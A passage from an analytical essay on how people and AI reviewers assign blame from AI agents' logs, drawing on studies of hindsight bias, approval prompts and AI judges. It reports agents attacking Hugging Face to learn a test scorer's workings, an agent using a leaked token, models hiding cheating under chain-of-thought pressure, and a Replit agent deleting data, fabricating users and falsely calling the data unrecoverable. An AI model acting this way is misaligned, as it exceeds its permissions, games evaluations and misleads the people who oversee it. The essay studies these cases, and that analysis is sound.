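OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Engineers expanded this monitoring after the attack, so they knew what to look for. The claim is hard to assess because the report does not include a false-alarm rate, and a monitor that raised alerts constantly would also have caught the agents. False alarms matter more under OpenAI's new rules, which expect staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe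 alert is false. Under the old rules, an earlier alert might not have been enough, because staff received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue.

### Can a reviewer trust the agent's written reasoning?

Most of the evidence about what the agents knew comes from their chains of thought, which may leave out what actually caused an action. Ezell and colleagues warn of this, citing research from 2023. They also cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which OpenAI's models wrote about cheating on tasks before doing it. The study found that strong training pressure on the chain of thought, such as penalising models for reasoning about cheating, can lead them to hide bad behaviour.

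How much a reviewer can trust the reasoning therefore depends partly on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which METR suggests is one possible reason the agents took little care over theirs. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents manipulating their reasoning to fool the test's scorer and found no evidence of it. OpenAI similarly describes its models as highly explicit about trying to deceive the scorer.

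An agent's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced its action. A reviewer can give considerable weight to a statement that an action was out of scope, because an agent has little reason to invent a confession. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that the agent saw no problem. If the storage agent wrote "these look like customer records" before deleting the folder, the reviewer can conclude that it had recognised the danger. But if it mentioned only the "unused" label and the fourteen months without access, the name "cust_old_2" may still have influenced it.

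An agent's actions can confirm its stated reasons. The agents on the board wrote that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags and reject any they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags and could have passed by submitting them, but they spent days looking for ways to satisfy the check. This would make little sense unless they believed what they had written.

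Motives are harder to establish. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. OpenAI drew on METR's work for its report but describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

METR used AI analysts to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack. The analysts found interest in the scorer in 97 agents and interest in solutions or other agents' records in 89. When they had to pick one main reason for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

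This disagreement affects how foreseeable the attack was. On 13 May, during training, an agent had searched Hugging Face for a missing file using a token, a kind of password, that a user had left exposed online. That is a closer precedent if the agents in July were looking for answers than if they were trying to find out how the scorer worked. It counts against the people who restarted the tests only if they knew about it, and OpenAI does not say whether anyone had noticed it before the restart.

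## Who is blamed when an AI agent causes harm?

Reviewers can use the same log to blame several parties, depending on which entry they treat as the cause. Suppose the storage agent had asked before running its clean-up, and the supervising engineer had clicked "approve". After the loss, a reviewer could find something in the log to use against each of four parties.

| Party | What the log shows | What a critic could say |
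|---|---|---|
| The agent | It deleted the folder without looking for a copy | It was careless |
| The supervisor | She approved the clean-up | She let it happen |
| The company that deployed the agent | The agent's account had permission to delete live folders | It gave an AI too much power |
| The developer of the model | The model's name and version | It sold an unreliable model |

All four criticisms could be fair. But the log shows the agent and the supervisor acting at particular minutes. The company chose the agent's permissions weeks earlier, perhaps in a meeting that the log doesn't cover, and the developer trained the model before that. A reviewer who works only from the log will therefore have more to write about the agent and the supervisor.

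### Do people judge machines by their results?

Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave nearly 6,000 people in the United States short stories in which either a person or a machine did the same thing. In one story, a tsunami threatens a town, and a politician or an algorithm must choose between saving half the people for certain and trying to save everyone, with a 50% chance of success. When the attempt to save everyone failed, participants thought the politician's decision was more morally right than the algorithm's. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people saw the politician as having tried to do the right thing and the algorithm as defective.

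To summarise dozens of such stories, they fitted a formula to more than 27,000 responses, with everything on a scale from 0 to 1:

wrongness = constant + *b*₁ × harm + *b*₂ × intention + *b*₃ × harm × intention

Harm and intention here are how harmful and how intentional participants thought the action was. For machines, *b*₁ was 0.345 and *b*₃ was 0.303. For humans, they were 0.182 and 0.513. If an action seems completely accidental, going from no harm to extreme harm therefore adds 0.345 to the wrongness of a machine's action but only 0.182 to a person's. If the action seems fully intentional, the same change adds nearly equal amounts, 0.648 for a machine and 0.695 for a person. Hidalgo and colleagues conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

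The claim that people judge machines by their outcomes is too simple. When the attempt to save the whole town succeeded, participants still rated the politician much more highly than the algorithm, which should have done very well if only the outcome counted. The claim also relies on participants' own ratings of harm, which depended partly on whether a person or a machine had acted. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption", meaning one that even its users would not believe.

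Other evidence is mixed. In Hidalgo and colleagues' stories about road accidents, participants judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver, but a falling tree or a pedestrian or dog in the road caused the accidents. They cite other research in which people blamed human drivers more, and suggest that the results differ because the accidents in that research came from mistakes. An AI agent deleting the wrong folder is closer to a mistake. Hidalgo and colleagues also repeated an earlier experiment in which people blamed humans for diverting a runaway train towards one miner to save four, and blamed robots for not doing so. With 200 participants, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, too small to rule out chance.

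In a later experiment, *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo tested whether people would judge a machine more like a person if it seemed more human. Changing how participants perceived the machine did change their judgements, although the same research group was testing its own idea. An agent's log may have a similar effect. It can include statements such as "I think this folder is unused", which a reviewer could treat as evidence of an intention. The participants who read about the tsunami algorithm had no such statements.

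Hidalgo and colleagues also asked where responsibility lies within an organisation. In several stories, a company's advertisement caused public outrage. Participants placed more of the responsibility on the company when an AI had designed the advertisement than when an employee had. They did the same when an AI songwriter plagiarised and when an AI wrote an offensive comedy sketch. These results suggest that when delegated work goes wrong, managers can pass blame to an AI less easily than to an employee.

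### Why the nearest human gets the blame

In those stories nobody stood between the AI and the company, but in practice a person is often assigned to watch the system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that this person takes the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, blaming the operator similarly protects the technology's reputation.

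One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The stall became so extreme that the computer treated its airspeed readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

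The rules for certifying autopilots made it more likely that the pilots would be blamed. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 had not failed, so any failure had to be the pilots'. The approval prompt in the storage example invites the same reasoning, that the software worked as designed because the agent asked and the supervisor agreed.

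A recording can also influence who is blamed. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian. The first headlines were about the car. Within days, the public saw video of the safety driver looking down at her lap and then gasping, and press coverage began to treat her as the cause. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Anyone could understand the video of the driver, but finding the software failures took specialists.

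Sometimes the machine is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. Newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that patients' complaints of pain were the technicians' only sign of the fault, and that the story became public nearly two years after the first overdose, after investigators had identified the manufacturer's error.

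Elish chose these cases to illustrate her idea and did not measure how often operators get the blame. Not all of the operators were blameless. There were concerns that the Uber driver had been watching a streamed programme, which would be a serious failure in someone whose only job was to monitor the car. A reviewer can hold her responsible for that without treating her as the only cause of the crash.

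Blame moves down to the operator in Elish's cases but up to the company in Hidalgo's stories. These seem to conflict, but the difference may depend on whether the record shows a person who had a chance to intervene. If so, adding an approval button could move blame from a company to its employee even when the button does little to prevent harm. No experiment described here tests this.

### When an AI saw what the human missed

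Researchers have tested more directly how an AI's output in the record affects the person beside it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan. These are the results for a case of bleeding in the brain:

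| What jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often it wrongly clears a scan | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The experiment shows how much an AI's answer changes the blame when the harm stays the same. It does not measure hindsight bias, because every juror knew that the bleed was there.

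Blaming the radiologist more for overruling a correct AI could be reasonable, because the AI's warning was information he had at the time. As with the storage supervisor's warnings, how much weight it deserves depends on how many of the AI's warnings are false. If 20 out of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of those and 50 of the others, only 26% of its flags are correct. A radiologist who looks carefully at a flagged scan and sees nothing has good reason to trust his own reading. Jurors who do not know these figures will probably assume the AI is nearly always right.

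According to Bernstein, people think AI "gets everything perfect", and error rates correct this belief. This explanation fits the harsh verdicts on radiologists who overruled the AI, but it fits the fall from 50% to 33% less well, because in that version the AI had missed the bleed too. Jurors who thought the AI was nearly perfect should already have concluded that the bleed was very hard to see. Perhaps the error rate just reminded them that some bleeds are missed by everyone.

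The radiologist Leonard Berlin described a similar difficulty in lawsuits without AI. According to a passage quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. An AI that marks the abnormality points it out before the trial begins.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the same research team then varied how many times the radiologist read the scan. All 282 participants read that an AI had flagged the scan and that the radiologist had wrongly found no bleed. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. This fell to 53% when he read it twice, once before seeing the AI's result and once after. The second reading is some evidence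 of care, but it made no difference to the patient. Companies that design approval steps for AI agents could learn to make their staff look careful in the log without catching more errors.

In these cases the radiologist who disagreed with the AI was always wrong. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examined a less clear-cut situation, in which a cancer patient came to harm after receiving a standard or an unusual dose of chemotherapy. The AI had recommended one of the two doses, and the physician had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful physicians could have made the same decision.

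Of the 1,202 American participants, those who read that the physician had given the unusual dose on the AI's advice rated the decision 5.16 on average, compared with 4.74 when the physician had given it against the AI's advice. Ratings for the standard dose were also lower when the AI had recommended the unusual one (5.03 against 5.45). The AI's advice made a similar difference to ratings of the unusual dose among 248 German physicians, but almost none among 1,358 German lay people (4.80 against 4.73).

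The differences are modest, but for the Americans and the German physicians they favoured agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, thinks this gives radiologists a reason not to disagree with an AI, and that patients then undergo unnecessary tests. An engineer supervising an agent could face the same incentive. If monitoring software raises a warning and she lets the agent continue, the log will contain the warning she overruled. Stopping the agent at every warning would protect her but prevent a great deal of useful work.

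### Which of several AI systems went wrong?

When several AI systems contribute to a result, people may also correct the wrong one. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analysed 26 people playing a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend, and another how many should attack. A message at the end of each game gave the final score.

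The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players often left their defence unchanged and delayed their attacks instead, though the timing of attacks mattered less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the process because they learned the result only after a series of decisions.

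The experiment supports this only weakly. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played the next game, and they acknowledge that players may have delayed attacks to keep aircraft in reserve for defence. Those players would have identified the right problem but chosen a poor remedy. The experiment also had no version of the game with immediate feedback, so it cannot show that the delay caused the mistake. A reviewer with a complete log could examine each decision separately, which players could not do during a game, but she would still have to work out which decisions affected the result.

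### The Replit and Amazon deletions

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay that draws on press reports, describes an incident with an AI coding agent made by the software company Replit. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building a prototype with the agent and had set limits on it, some in capital letters. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records of business executives. It also created about 4,000 fake user records and falsely told Lemkin that the deleted data could not be recovered.

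Lemkin blamed the agent, complaining that it had ignored his instructions. In exchanges he published, the agent agreed and wrote that it had panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, blamed the product for letting the agent reach live data. He called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from those holding live data.

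These explanations are compatible, but they lead to different remedies. If the cause was disobedience, Replit needed a more obedient model, whereas if it was access to live data, separating the databases would protect customers even from a disobedient one. Replit's account is more convincing for choosing a remedy because admitting a design fault was against the company's interest, and because a company can check that two databases are separate much more easily than that a model will always obey.

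Huang writes that the agent invented the fake users "to cover the damage". A reviewer could test this claim about motive by checking whether the agent created the fake records before or after the deletion. If it created them before, they cannot have been a cover-up, even if they look suspicious to someone who already knows the data was deleted.

Amazon's own AI coding tool caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. Huang links the outage to an internal target, set a few weeks earlier, for engineers to use the tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Amazon publicly blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader access permissions than they should have had and that the same thing could have happened with any tool.

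Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, but so would a tool that chose a less drastic repair. Calling the outage user error protects the reputation of a product that Amazon sells to other companies, much as blaming a pilot protects the reputation of an autopilot. It also leaves open who gave the engineer those permissions. If they were a company default, the person responsible was not the user. Huang's account also has a gap, because the timing of the target does not show that the target led this engineer to use the tool for this job.

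### What is an agent's confession worth?

The Replit agent's statement that it had panicked differs from a person's confession, which can draw on memories that nobody else has. An AI agent usually has only the text in its context. If that text includes the log of its actions, the confession adds little, because the reviewer can read the same log. Without the log, the agent is guessing. In both cases, the agent writes its explanation after being told about the damage, and often after being accused of causing it.

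The agent might even confess to something it did not do. Huang describes another case, in which a researcher at Meta told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she replied. The agent's memory system dropped this instruction, and it began deleting her messages. If she had then shown it the instruction and asked why it disobeyed, it could easily have apologised for ignoring a rule that was not in its memory when it acted. A reviewer who relied on the apology would blame disobedience and miss the faulty memory system.

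Such an apology is weak evidence that the agent disregarded an instruction. Suppose a reviewer thinks the agent is equally likely to have disregarded the instruction or to have lost it. An agent trained to be polite might apologise for disregarding the instruction in 95% of cases where it did so and 90% of cases where it had lost it. By Bayes' rule, the apology then raises the probability of disregard from 50% to only 51%. The figures are invented, but the apology is weak evidence whenever the agent would be about as likely to write it in either case.

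A confession can still be useful if it contains something a reviewer can check. If the agent names the command that deleted the data, she can look for it in the log. The agent's false claim that the data was unrecoverable is also important evidence of what it did after the deletion, because a user who believed it might have given up on a possible recovery. She should prefer what the agent wrote before the deletion as evidence of its reasons, because knowledge of the damage cannot have shaped that reasoning, though it may be incomplete.

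An agent's apology may also affect who gets the blame. "I panicked" suggests a lapse by the agent, and a reader who accepts that explanation has less reason to ask why the agent could delete live data. This effect is plausible, but the experiments on blame did not test it.

### Do 47 approvals add up to consent?

Huang argues that people authorise a task, such as building a database, while an agent's permissions apply to single operations, such as running a command. The harm appears only in the outcome. A log might show "forty-seven green lights" from a user who never agreed to that outcome.

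Suppose the supervisor approved 47 steps of the storage clean-up, and each carried a 0.5% chance of serious damage that the prompt did not mention. She could reasonably accept each risk. But if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one step causes serious damage is 1 − 0.995⁴⁷, or about 21%. Nobody asked her to accept that combined risk. After the loss, a reviewer who sees 47 approvals listed before the deletion can easily read them as 47 chances to stop it.

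Before treating an approval as informed consent, the reviewer needs to know what the supervisor saw when she gave it. A prompt such as "Run cleanup.sh?" gives her almost no information about which folders the script will delete. The log may list those folders directly below her approval, so the reviewer sees both, but she saw only the script's name. If she approved all 47 steps in three minutes, she probably did not read them, and the reviewer should ask whether her employer had given her time to do so.

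Huang's argument fits the Replit and Amazon cases less well than Huang suggests. Deleting 1,206 records or a whole cloud environment is drastic in itself, and a rule requiring separate confirmation for deletions could have caught either one without anyone adding up the earlier steps. The argument works better for harm that builds up gradually, as when an agent moves files one at a time until nobody can find them.

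Laws that require human oversight may make misleading approval records more common. Huang notes that the European Union's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't specify whether the overseer must check individual operations or the overall result. A company could try to comply by adding more prompts, which would produce a log with a named employee's approval beside every step. Some of those approvals would deserve the weight reviewers give them. For example, if the last prompt had read "Permanently delete cust_old_2? No backup found", the supervisor's click would be strong evidence that she knew the risk and accepted it.

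## Do AI models that review logs share these biases?

Companies increasingly use AI models to review the logs of other AI models. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents now produce too many logs for people to grade by hand, and that the logs are long, complex and often hard to follow without specialist knowledge. METR's investigators used AI analysts on the Hugging Face transcripts for much the same reason. AI reviewers are also cheap. In experiments reported in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model scored every action an agent took during training for $22 to $30 per training run.

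AI reviewers' verdicts matter because companies use them to decide whether an agent completed a task and which behaviour to reward in training, and models may draw on them when writing lessons for later runs. AI reviewers have many known faults. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several, including favouring longer answers and answers in a particular position, neither of which involves hindsight. Testing a model for hindsight or outcome bias requires the method researchers used on doctors and judges, which changes only the ending of a case.

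### Does knowing the ending change a model's judgement?

*Exploring the psychology of LLMs' moral and legal reasoning* (2024), by Guilherme Almeida and colleagues, tested language models on tasks from experimental psychology. In one task about legal responsibility, the models showed larger hindsight effects than people did. Developers have since replaced those models several times.

Matsuura and colleagues (2026) had models compare clinical timelines. The models' judgements shifted with the outcome in a way consistent with hindsight bias, according to Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. The shift may not be entirely bias, because later entries in a patient's record can be real evidence about an earlier day. If a scan on Friday shows an abscess, a reader should change her mind about what caused Monday's fever, but not about what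 the doctor could have concluded on Monday.

Jhang's own study nearly repeats Fischhoff's second experiment on current models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible consequences. In one conversation, a model used only the situation to estimate how likely a consequence was. In a fresh conversation, Jhang told the model that the consequence had happened, but instructed it to ignore this and predict from the situation alone.

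Fischhoff's students overrated the reported ending by 9.2 points under a similar instruction, while these three models gave it slightly lower estimates than when they had not known the ending. The models may have overcorrected, though Jhang could not identify the cause. When Jhang removed the instruction to set the ending aside, Sonnet's estimates rose by 3.93 points and Gemini's, on its higher setting, by 0.85 points. At least for Sonnet, then, the instruction helped keep estimates down. A company that asks a model to "find out what went wrong" has probably not included that instruction.

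This is a preprint by a single author, and its everyday situations involve no agent to blame. The situations come from a public dataset, so the models' training data may have included some of them, along with their endings. If so, the estimates made when the ending was not shown would already be too high, and the experiment would understate the bias.

None of these three studies used an agent's log. One test would be to give current models the log of the deleted folder with each of its two endings and compare how they rate the decision to delete. No study described here has done this, so we don't yet know whether AI reviewers show outcome bias when they judge agents' decisions.

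### Finding the clue afterwards

A reviewer who has the whole record can also misjudge how easy it was to find the important part. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, used medical cases and the model GPT-5.5 to measure how much easier the complete record makes this. In one condition, the model had to ask for facts about a patient one at a time. In the other, it read the complete case, without the official diagnosis, and listed the most useful facts in order. A fresh copy of the model then made a diagnosis from the facts gathered so far.

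After three requests, the diagnosis was correct in 33.1% of 181 cases. With the first three facts from the list made afterwards, it was correct in 73.5%. Part of the gap arose because many requests produced nothing new, so three requests yielded only about two facts on average. When Ling cut the list to the same number of facts, the diagnosis was still correct in 63.0% of cases. Letting the model choose from a fixed menu of requests did not close the gap.

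In 64.6% of the cases, the model did not obtain the fact it later ranked first in any of its first six requests. The same model, reviewing an agent's log, could confidently name the decisive entry and criticise the agent for not looking there, even though it probably would not have looked there itself. This is an inference about reviewers, because Ling did not ask the models how easy the facts had been to find.

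The list made afterwards has an advantage besides better recognition of useful facts. A model that has read the whole case presumably has a diagnosis in mind when it picks the facts, and facts picked to support a diagnosis will lead another reader to the same one. An investigator who searches a cockpit recording for signs of haste does something similar. Ling's main results cover only cases that the model could diagnose from the complete record, so that diagnosis was usually right. After an accident, nothing ensures that the reviewer's first theory is right.

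### Did the action help, or was it wise?

Knowing what happened next helps a reviewer judge what an action caused. Liu and colleagues tested six models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. The models first acted as agents and then judged recorded actions.

When acting as agents, the models tended to do whichever part of a task they could finish first. Asked to put a heated mug on a table, they often put the cold mug there because that took only one command. One model, JEV, which returns choices and scores instead of text, completed 70.8% of the tasks that required two steps in any order, but only 14.7% of those in which one step had to come first.

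The models scored whether an action had helped to achieve the goal. In a prefix review, they saw the record only up to that action. In other reviews, they saw the whole record with the label of success or failure removed. On actions from successful runs, taken at points where the agent could have made the easy mistake, JEV's average score rose from 0.41 in the prefix review to 0.59 with the whole record. The other five models' scores rose too. An action that looks like a detour in the prefix, such as carrying a cold mug away from the table, can prove useful when the agent later puts the mug in the microwave.

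A model might raise its scores simply because it can see that the run went well. Liu and colleagues checked this with 462 runs that each contained at least one action that achieved part of the goal and one that changed nothing. These are JEV's average scores when it could see the whole record:

| Question | Action achieved part of the goal | Other action | Action changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
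| Will the task succeed after this action? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did this action help achieve the goal? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

The first question hardly distinguishes useful actions from useless ones, because by then the answer is the same for every action in the run. The second makes the model look at each action. A small model trained on JEV's answers to the second question completed 82.9% of its tasks, compared with 69.3% when it learned from answers to the first question and 72.8% when it learned only from whether each run succeeded.

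However, an action that helped was not necessarily a good decision. Suppose an agent has to find a mug in one of ten closed cupboards and has no clue which. It opens the fourth and finds the mug. The later record shows that this action helped, but opening any other cupboard would have been just as sensible. A reviewer who credits the agent with good judgement shows outcome bias. Such luck tends to even out over thousands of training runs, but a reviewer of one incident has only one run.

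The deletion of "cust_old_2" raises the same problem in a case that ended badly. A reviewer needs the later entries to establish that the deletion destroyed the only copy of the customer records, but they can only distract her when she uses the earlier entries to establish what the agent could have foreseen.

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the lower score from the prefix review reflects a judge's failure to recognise a useful action. In a review of foreseeability, a low score could be correct, because the action's value was unclear at the time. Liu and colleagues did not ask the models about foreseeability, so their results do not show how much the later record would distort judgements of it.

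### Reviewers that see only the result

Some AI reviewers judge how well an agent handled a case from only the user's request and the agent's final reply, without seeing the agent's actions. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this kind of review on a simulated customer-support desk, with 100 correct runs and 300 copies that each contained one inserted fault. In one type of fault, the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible.

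Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct runs they were made from just as often, because the text it read was the same. Across all six types, if 5% of a company's runs were faulty, only about 9% of the runs this model flagged would actually be faulty.

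When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, the model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It did worse when it saw every step but was asked to judge only the reply, so the question it was asked mattered here too.

A reviewer that reads only the reply misses the same cases as a reviewer with outcome bias, but it isn't showing that bias, because it has no information about the process to neglect. If an agent skips the eligibility check and the customer happens to be eligible, the reviewer passes a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but by chance did not.

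Some reviewers neglect the steps even when they see them. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* describes "fallacy oversight", in which an AI judge ignores logical errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. This closely resembles outcome bias, except that a correct result may also be evidence about the reasoning.

Even when it checked the steps, Mohammadi's reviewer often let through replies in which the agent promised the customer something the records did not support. Of four invented promises, it caught one every time, and the other three only once in 42 runs. A smaller model flagged all 100 correct runs as faulty. Mohammadi tested small models that were already old on short, simple runs. Larger models may do better, but real logs are also much harder to check.

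### When somebody has already given a verdict

After harm, a reviewer usually receives the log with a complaint or a note from a colleague who has already decided what went wrong. Brown and colleagues tested how such a note affects AI reviewers that could check the facts themselves by querying a database or running a program. They used four models and five sets of tasks with known correct verdicts.

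Each model judged a run, then judged it again with a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the run and confidently reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the models reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The reviewing model counted the rows and confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the agent.

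In 67% to 75% of these reversals by the two Claude models, the reviewer investigated, stated the correct conclusion, and then deferred to the expert. The Claude models changed correct verdicts more often in reviews where they did more work, although the correlation was weak and they may have worked longer on the harder cases. Reviewers reversed about one correct verdict in ten even when the remark came from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the run.

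A reviewer who could not check the database would be right to give an expert's opinion some weight. Brown and colleagues treat the note as irrelevant because they invented it, but the models could not have known that. The models' mistake was to trust a stranger's confident note over a count they had just made themselves. In four of the five sets of tasks, notes that claimed failure did more damage than notes that claimed success. This is worrying for reviews after harm, where the notes will mostly claim failure.

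Deference of this kind is separate from hindsight bias, because the note contains a judgment rather than an outcome. Incident reports often contain both. A reviewer that reads "The agent wrongly deleted the only copy of the customer records" learns the outcome, but also learns from the word "wrongly" that the report's writer blames the agent. If the reviewer then judges the agent harshly, nobody can tell whether the outcome or the word "wrongly" was the cause.

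Scores from earlier reviews can have a similar effect. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested two remedies, step-by-step reasoning and an explicit warning about the bias, on one model and one task. Neither reduced the effect. In the drawbridge trial, the judge's warning about hindsight didn't reduce the bias among Stanford students either.

### Whose fault was it, and at which step?

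A model's verdict can also depend on whether it judges a failure as its own or as someone else's. In social psychology, actor-observer asymmetry is people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on those people. In *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested AI models for this asymmetry with 200 invented records of failed tasks. They had GPT-5.1 write the records so that each failure could be blamed on either the agent or its circumstances. Each model read every record twice, once as the agent reflecting on its own work and once as an outside auditor, and had to pick one of the two causes each time.

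In 23% to 31% of cases based on records of two agents working together, the six models blamed circumstances when they took the agent's role but blamed the agent when they took the auditor's role. The opposite switch happened in 3% to 10% of cases, which gives a rough idea of how often answers change by chance. The cases had no right answer, so the results cannot show which role gives the fairer verdict.

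In records of a person working with an agent, GPT-5.1 was much more consistent, blaming the agent in both roles in 94% of cases, even though the possible causes included vague instructions from the person. This is the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame. If the supervisor had badly worded the request to tidy the storage, a reviewer like GPT-5.1 might overlook the wording.

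Agents can appear to excuse themselves because of their position in a chain of work. For *Audit Without Verification* (2026), researchers inserted a fault into work that passed along a chain of agents from several companies, and tested whether the agents could tell where it began. In chains divided among three companies, agents based on GPT models identified the source 13.4% of the time when it was in their own company's part of the chain, and 44.3% when it was in another's. But agents in the company where the fault began were also closer to its source, and they blamed whoever had handed them the work. The difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for distance from the fault. Even in a chain with only one company, accuracy ranged from 5.4% to 97.7% depending on where the fault was. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model the same record in both roles.

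AI reviewers are moderately good at finding the step at which a simple failure began. Mohammadi's step-checking reviewer named exactly the right step for 84% of the faults it detected, which was 72% of all faults. These figures may be slightly low, because when an agent stopped too early, Mohammadi marked the reviewer wrong for naming the missing next step instead of the last step taken.

Explaining the failure is harder. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used tasks with a known cause and had models decide whether an agent had lacked the necessary evidence, reasoned badly from it, or been right. Three open models chose correctly in 43% to 55% of cases on financial questions and 34% to 56% on database queries. Random guessing would give 33%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for this task reached 71% on financial questions and 61% on database queries. Stronger models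 would probably do better without special training.

These tests also have an advantage over real incidents, because when a researcher inserts one fault, exactly one step is the source. In the case of the deleted folder, a reviewer could reasonably name the deletion, the missing check for a copy, or an approval forty steps earlier, so accuracy can't be scored until somebody decides which of them counts. Even naming the right step doesn't show whether anyone could have foreseen the harm.

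### Can a summary give the ending away?

Long logs take a long time to read, so reviewers often start from a summary. An audit of medical tests for AI models suggests that deleting the outcome from a summary could do very little to prevent hindsight bias if whoever wrote the summary knew the outcome.

These tests use real hospital cases, usually rewritten from notes that doctors made after they knew the diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four models different accounts of the same patients. The models diagnosed 25.4% of cases correctly from the record made on arrival in the emergency department plus the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7% from summaries like those in the tests, and 45.3% from the history in the hospital's discharge notes.

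Removing the names of diagnoses lowered accuracy by a few points for every account, but the gap between the summaries and the arrival records stayed at about 14 points. The summaries still contained words such as "melena", the black stools that point to bleeding in the gut. Writing style explained little of the gap, since rewriting the arrival records as a narrative raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gaps appeared again, slightly smaller, in a second group of patients.

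Some of the extra information in the summaries was probably available at the bedside. The arrival records did not include the doctor's notes of what the patient said, and a patient with melena may well have mentioned it. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. The makers of these tests had been guarding against a smaller danger, that the AI models they use to invent missing laboratory results would be influenced by knowing the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues found that giving those models the diagnosis changed how strongly the results pointed to it by at most 1.4 percentage points.

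The same thing could easily happen with an agent's log, although Zhu and colleagues studied only medical records. Suppose the storage agent deleted 300 folders that night. A summary written after the loss would probably name "cust_old_2" and leave out the other 299. Even if the summary stopped before the deletion and never mentioned harm, a reader would know which folder to worry about. No folder would stand out in the raw log up to the deletion, but a reviewer who receives a log that stops at one particular deletion may still guess why it stops there.

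## What wrong lessons do reviewers draw from logs?

A review after harm usually ends with a recommendation, such as a new rule for staff or a note that an AI agent will read before its next task. If the reviewer judged the decision by its outcome, the recommendation may lead an organisation to abandon a sound practice after bad luck or keep an unsound one after good luck.

Both errors become more likely when a company opens its logs only after something has gone wrong. Reviewers then see the occasional failures of sound practices but not their many successes, and they miss unsound practices that have not yet caused harm.

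### A rule from one bad run

Suppose the storage agent deletes 2,000 folders labeled "unused" in a year and never makes a backup first. If the company still needed one in twenty, as in its audit, that makes 100 folders. By chance, 96 of them had a copy elsewhere, but the other four, including "cust_old_2", did not.

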